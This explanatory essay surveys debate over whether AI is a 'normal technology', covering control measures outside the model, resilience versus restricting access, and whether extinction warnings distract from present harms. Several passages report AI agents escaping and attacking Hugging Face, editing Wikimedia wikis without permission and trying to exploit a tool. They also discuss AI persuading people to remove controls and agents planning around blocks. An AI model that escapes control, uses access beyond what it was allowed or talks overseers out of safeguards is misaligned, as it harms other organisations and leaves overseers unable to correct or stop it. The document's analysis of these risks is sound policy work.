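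Hospitals have good reason to adopt AI slowly. An American program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

But the premise that adoption is slow applies only to people who wait for an institution's approval. A hospital may spend years evaluating a chatbot, while a patient can ask one about chest pain tonight. Criminals can also use AI without reorganising a workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect gradual job losses, but not a gradual increase in cyberattacks.

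### Control from outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training alone can make a model safe. A request for a persuasive email to an accountant can look the same whether it is for marketing or for a plan to steal a password. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters. A company can also give an agent access only to the files it needs, monitor it, and install a circuit breaker that halts it if something goes wrong.

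Many people who fear superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent AI from gaining that power. They expected companies to help out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with a factory.

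An AI is harder to control from outside if it can persuade people to remove the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than debaters and fundraisers. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, since people often give to charity willingly. But AI's advantage seemed to depend largely on speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor had called irrelevant in most areas.

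The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI had more expertise than almost any other company, and its agents still escaped. In a September newsletter article, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

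They still think the premise is sound. They argue that known methods would have prevented the attack, though stopping more capable agents will require better ones. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for managing safety internally. They also point out that the agents revealed themselves while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to do serious harm, as one would expect if the danger grows gradually.

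Later evidence on this point is mixed. Willison (2026) reports that in October Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, confirmed that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis without permission, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases. The harm was small. However, the edits seem to have begun on 12 May, almost five months earlier, and a more capable system could do much more harm in that time.

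These incidents also weaken the argument that countries have no reason to race into unsafe uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, compare it with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race because a careless country would mainly harm itself. But OpenAI's agents harmed other organisations, and an agent can attack a computer abroad as easily as a nearby one. Nuclear fallout can also cross borders, as it did in April 1986, when workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl detected it before the Soviet government had announced the disaster.

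### Resilience or restriction

Cities cope with fire partly by restricting explosives, but also with sprinklers, fire doors and fire brigades. Resilience against AI could similarly include paying people to report security flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping schools and hospitals defend their computers. Nonproliferation, like the restrictions on explosives, would mean limiting access, through licences for developers or a ban on publishing powerful models.

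Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so governments would have to keep tightening the rules. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, but it later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Nonproliferation also depends on a single barrier, so if somebody steals a model, there may be no other defences.

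Their second essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been gradual. But he fears that AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields, in ways its developers don't foresee, and he thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

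A delay of a few months can be worthwhile if software companies use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that restricting access might help in the short run. Resilience has a practical weakness too. It requires many agencies and businesses to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Congress might not fund a security programme for hospitals, for example.

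The choice matters most for harms that nobody would survive to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning its true probability may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled that out. But astronomers knew exactly what to measure, and observing the asteroid didn't make an impact more likely. In AI, researchers are still working out how to measure the danger while developers build more capable systems.

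Most resilience measures would help whether or not AI stays a normal technology. According to RAND, resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe, more systemic and more easily transmitted. The exception among these measures is releasing powerful models to everyone. This limits the power of a few companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still promote such releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

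### What both camps accept

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. In November 2025 they and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps agree that:

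- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal.
- AI may soon match experts on most existing tests, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
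- Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and governments need their own experts.
- Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen about what limits AI progress. An AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI itself will require this kind of slow learning from the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. They also expect outside controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment essential.

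Other replies concern the word "normal". The philosopher Dan Williams told Yascha Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that AI would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but in much less time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 online essay, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's view mainly to wishful thinking. Even if this is right, it has no bearing on whether the view is true.

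People can doubt that AI will cause extinction without doubting its abilities. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. But in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan puts extinction by AI in the same class as an alien invasion.

In July 2026 Narayanan said the normal-technology view was correct unless a break with the past occurred, for example through AI that improves itself. This is more modest than an unconditional prediction, but also harder to refute, because slow change supports the view and sudden change falls outside it. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* recalls Narayanan saying, more specifically, that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. To apply that test, people would have to agree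 on how often the assistant may fail.

### Electricity, nuclear power and the internet

| | Electricity | Nuclear power | Internet | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth of use | Almost every home and industry | Mostly generating electricity | Almost every home and industry | Potentially most work that involves information |
| Speed of spread | Half of American homes about 43 years after Edison's first central station | Peak of about 17% of world electricity, some 40 years after the first plant | Half of American adults about nine years after the web became public | Half of American adults under 65 less than three years after ChatGPT |
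| Autonomy | None | Automatic controls for foreseen situations | Malicious programs can spread by themselves | Agents choose their own steps |
| Reversibility | Possible, at immense cost | Plants can close, but the waste remains | Hard to withdraw information once people have copied it | Developers can withdraw a model from their own servers, but not downloaded copies |
| Shared dependence | Regional grids | Regional grids and common reactor designs | A few large cloud companies | A few models, chip makers and cloud companies |

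On four of these properties, AI differs from earlier technologies only in degree. Electricity is at least as widely used as AI. AI reached people faster largely because they already had phones and internet connections, whereas electricity companies had to run wires to each house. Encryption software was just as hard to recall once people had copied it. Large numbers of people also depended on the same system long before AI, and in August 2003 a single blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. A widely used AI model can fail less visibly than a power grid, but the same is true of a widely used spreadsheet program.

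Autonomy makes AI agents different in kind from earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor think the Morris worm is a good analogy for what AI agents might soon do. In November 1988, this program spread by itself to an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. But it had only a few fixed ways of breaking in, and it was harmless once administrators had blocked them. An AI agent that is blocked can look for another way in or ask other agents for help. Limiting its access and fixing security flaws still help, as they did in 1988, but experience with earlier technologies doesn't show how well these defences work against something that can plan around them.

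### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics suspect that warnings about extinction serve AI companies' interests. An article in Undark questions why developers themselves are raising the alarm, and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with present harms. Even if that is their motive, the warnings may not distract the public from those harms.

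Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All were then asked how much various risks worried them. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

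This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply push out the other. But reading a few headlines influences people much less than years of news coverage does, and Hoes is careful about the conclusion, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments also didn't test funding or legislation, where one concern can displace another more directly. Suppose a research fund spends $60 million of its $100 million on present harms. If fear of extinction increases the fund to $150 million and the trustees divide it equally between present harms and extinction risk, research on present harms gains $15 million. If the fund stays at $100 million and they divide it the same way, that research loses $10 million. The public could be just as worried about bias in both cases.

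Lawmakers have limited time and money. The EU's Code of Practice gives extreme dangers priority over many threats to fundamental rights. However, the AI Act has separate rules for systems that select job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits, so the Code alone doesn't show that extreme dangers have drawn lawmakers' attention away from present harms. A better test would compare budgets, bills and enforcement before and after a surge of public concern about extinction, such as the one in September 2026.
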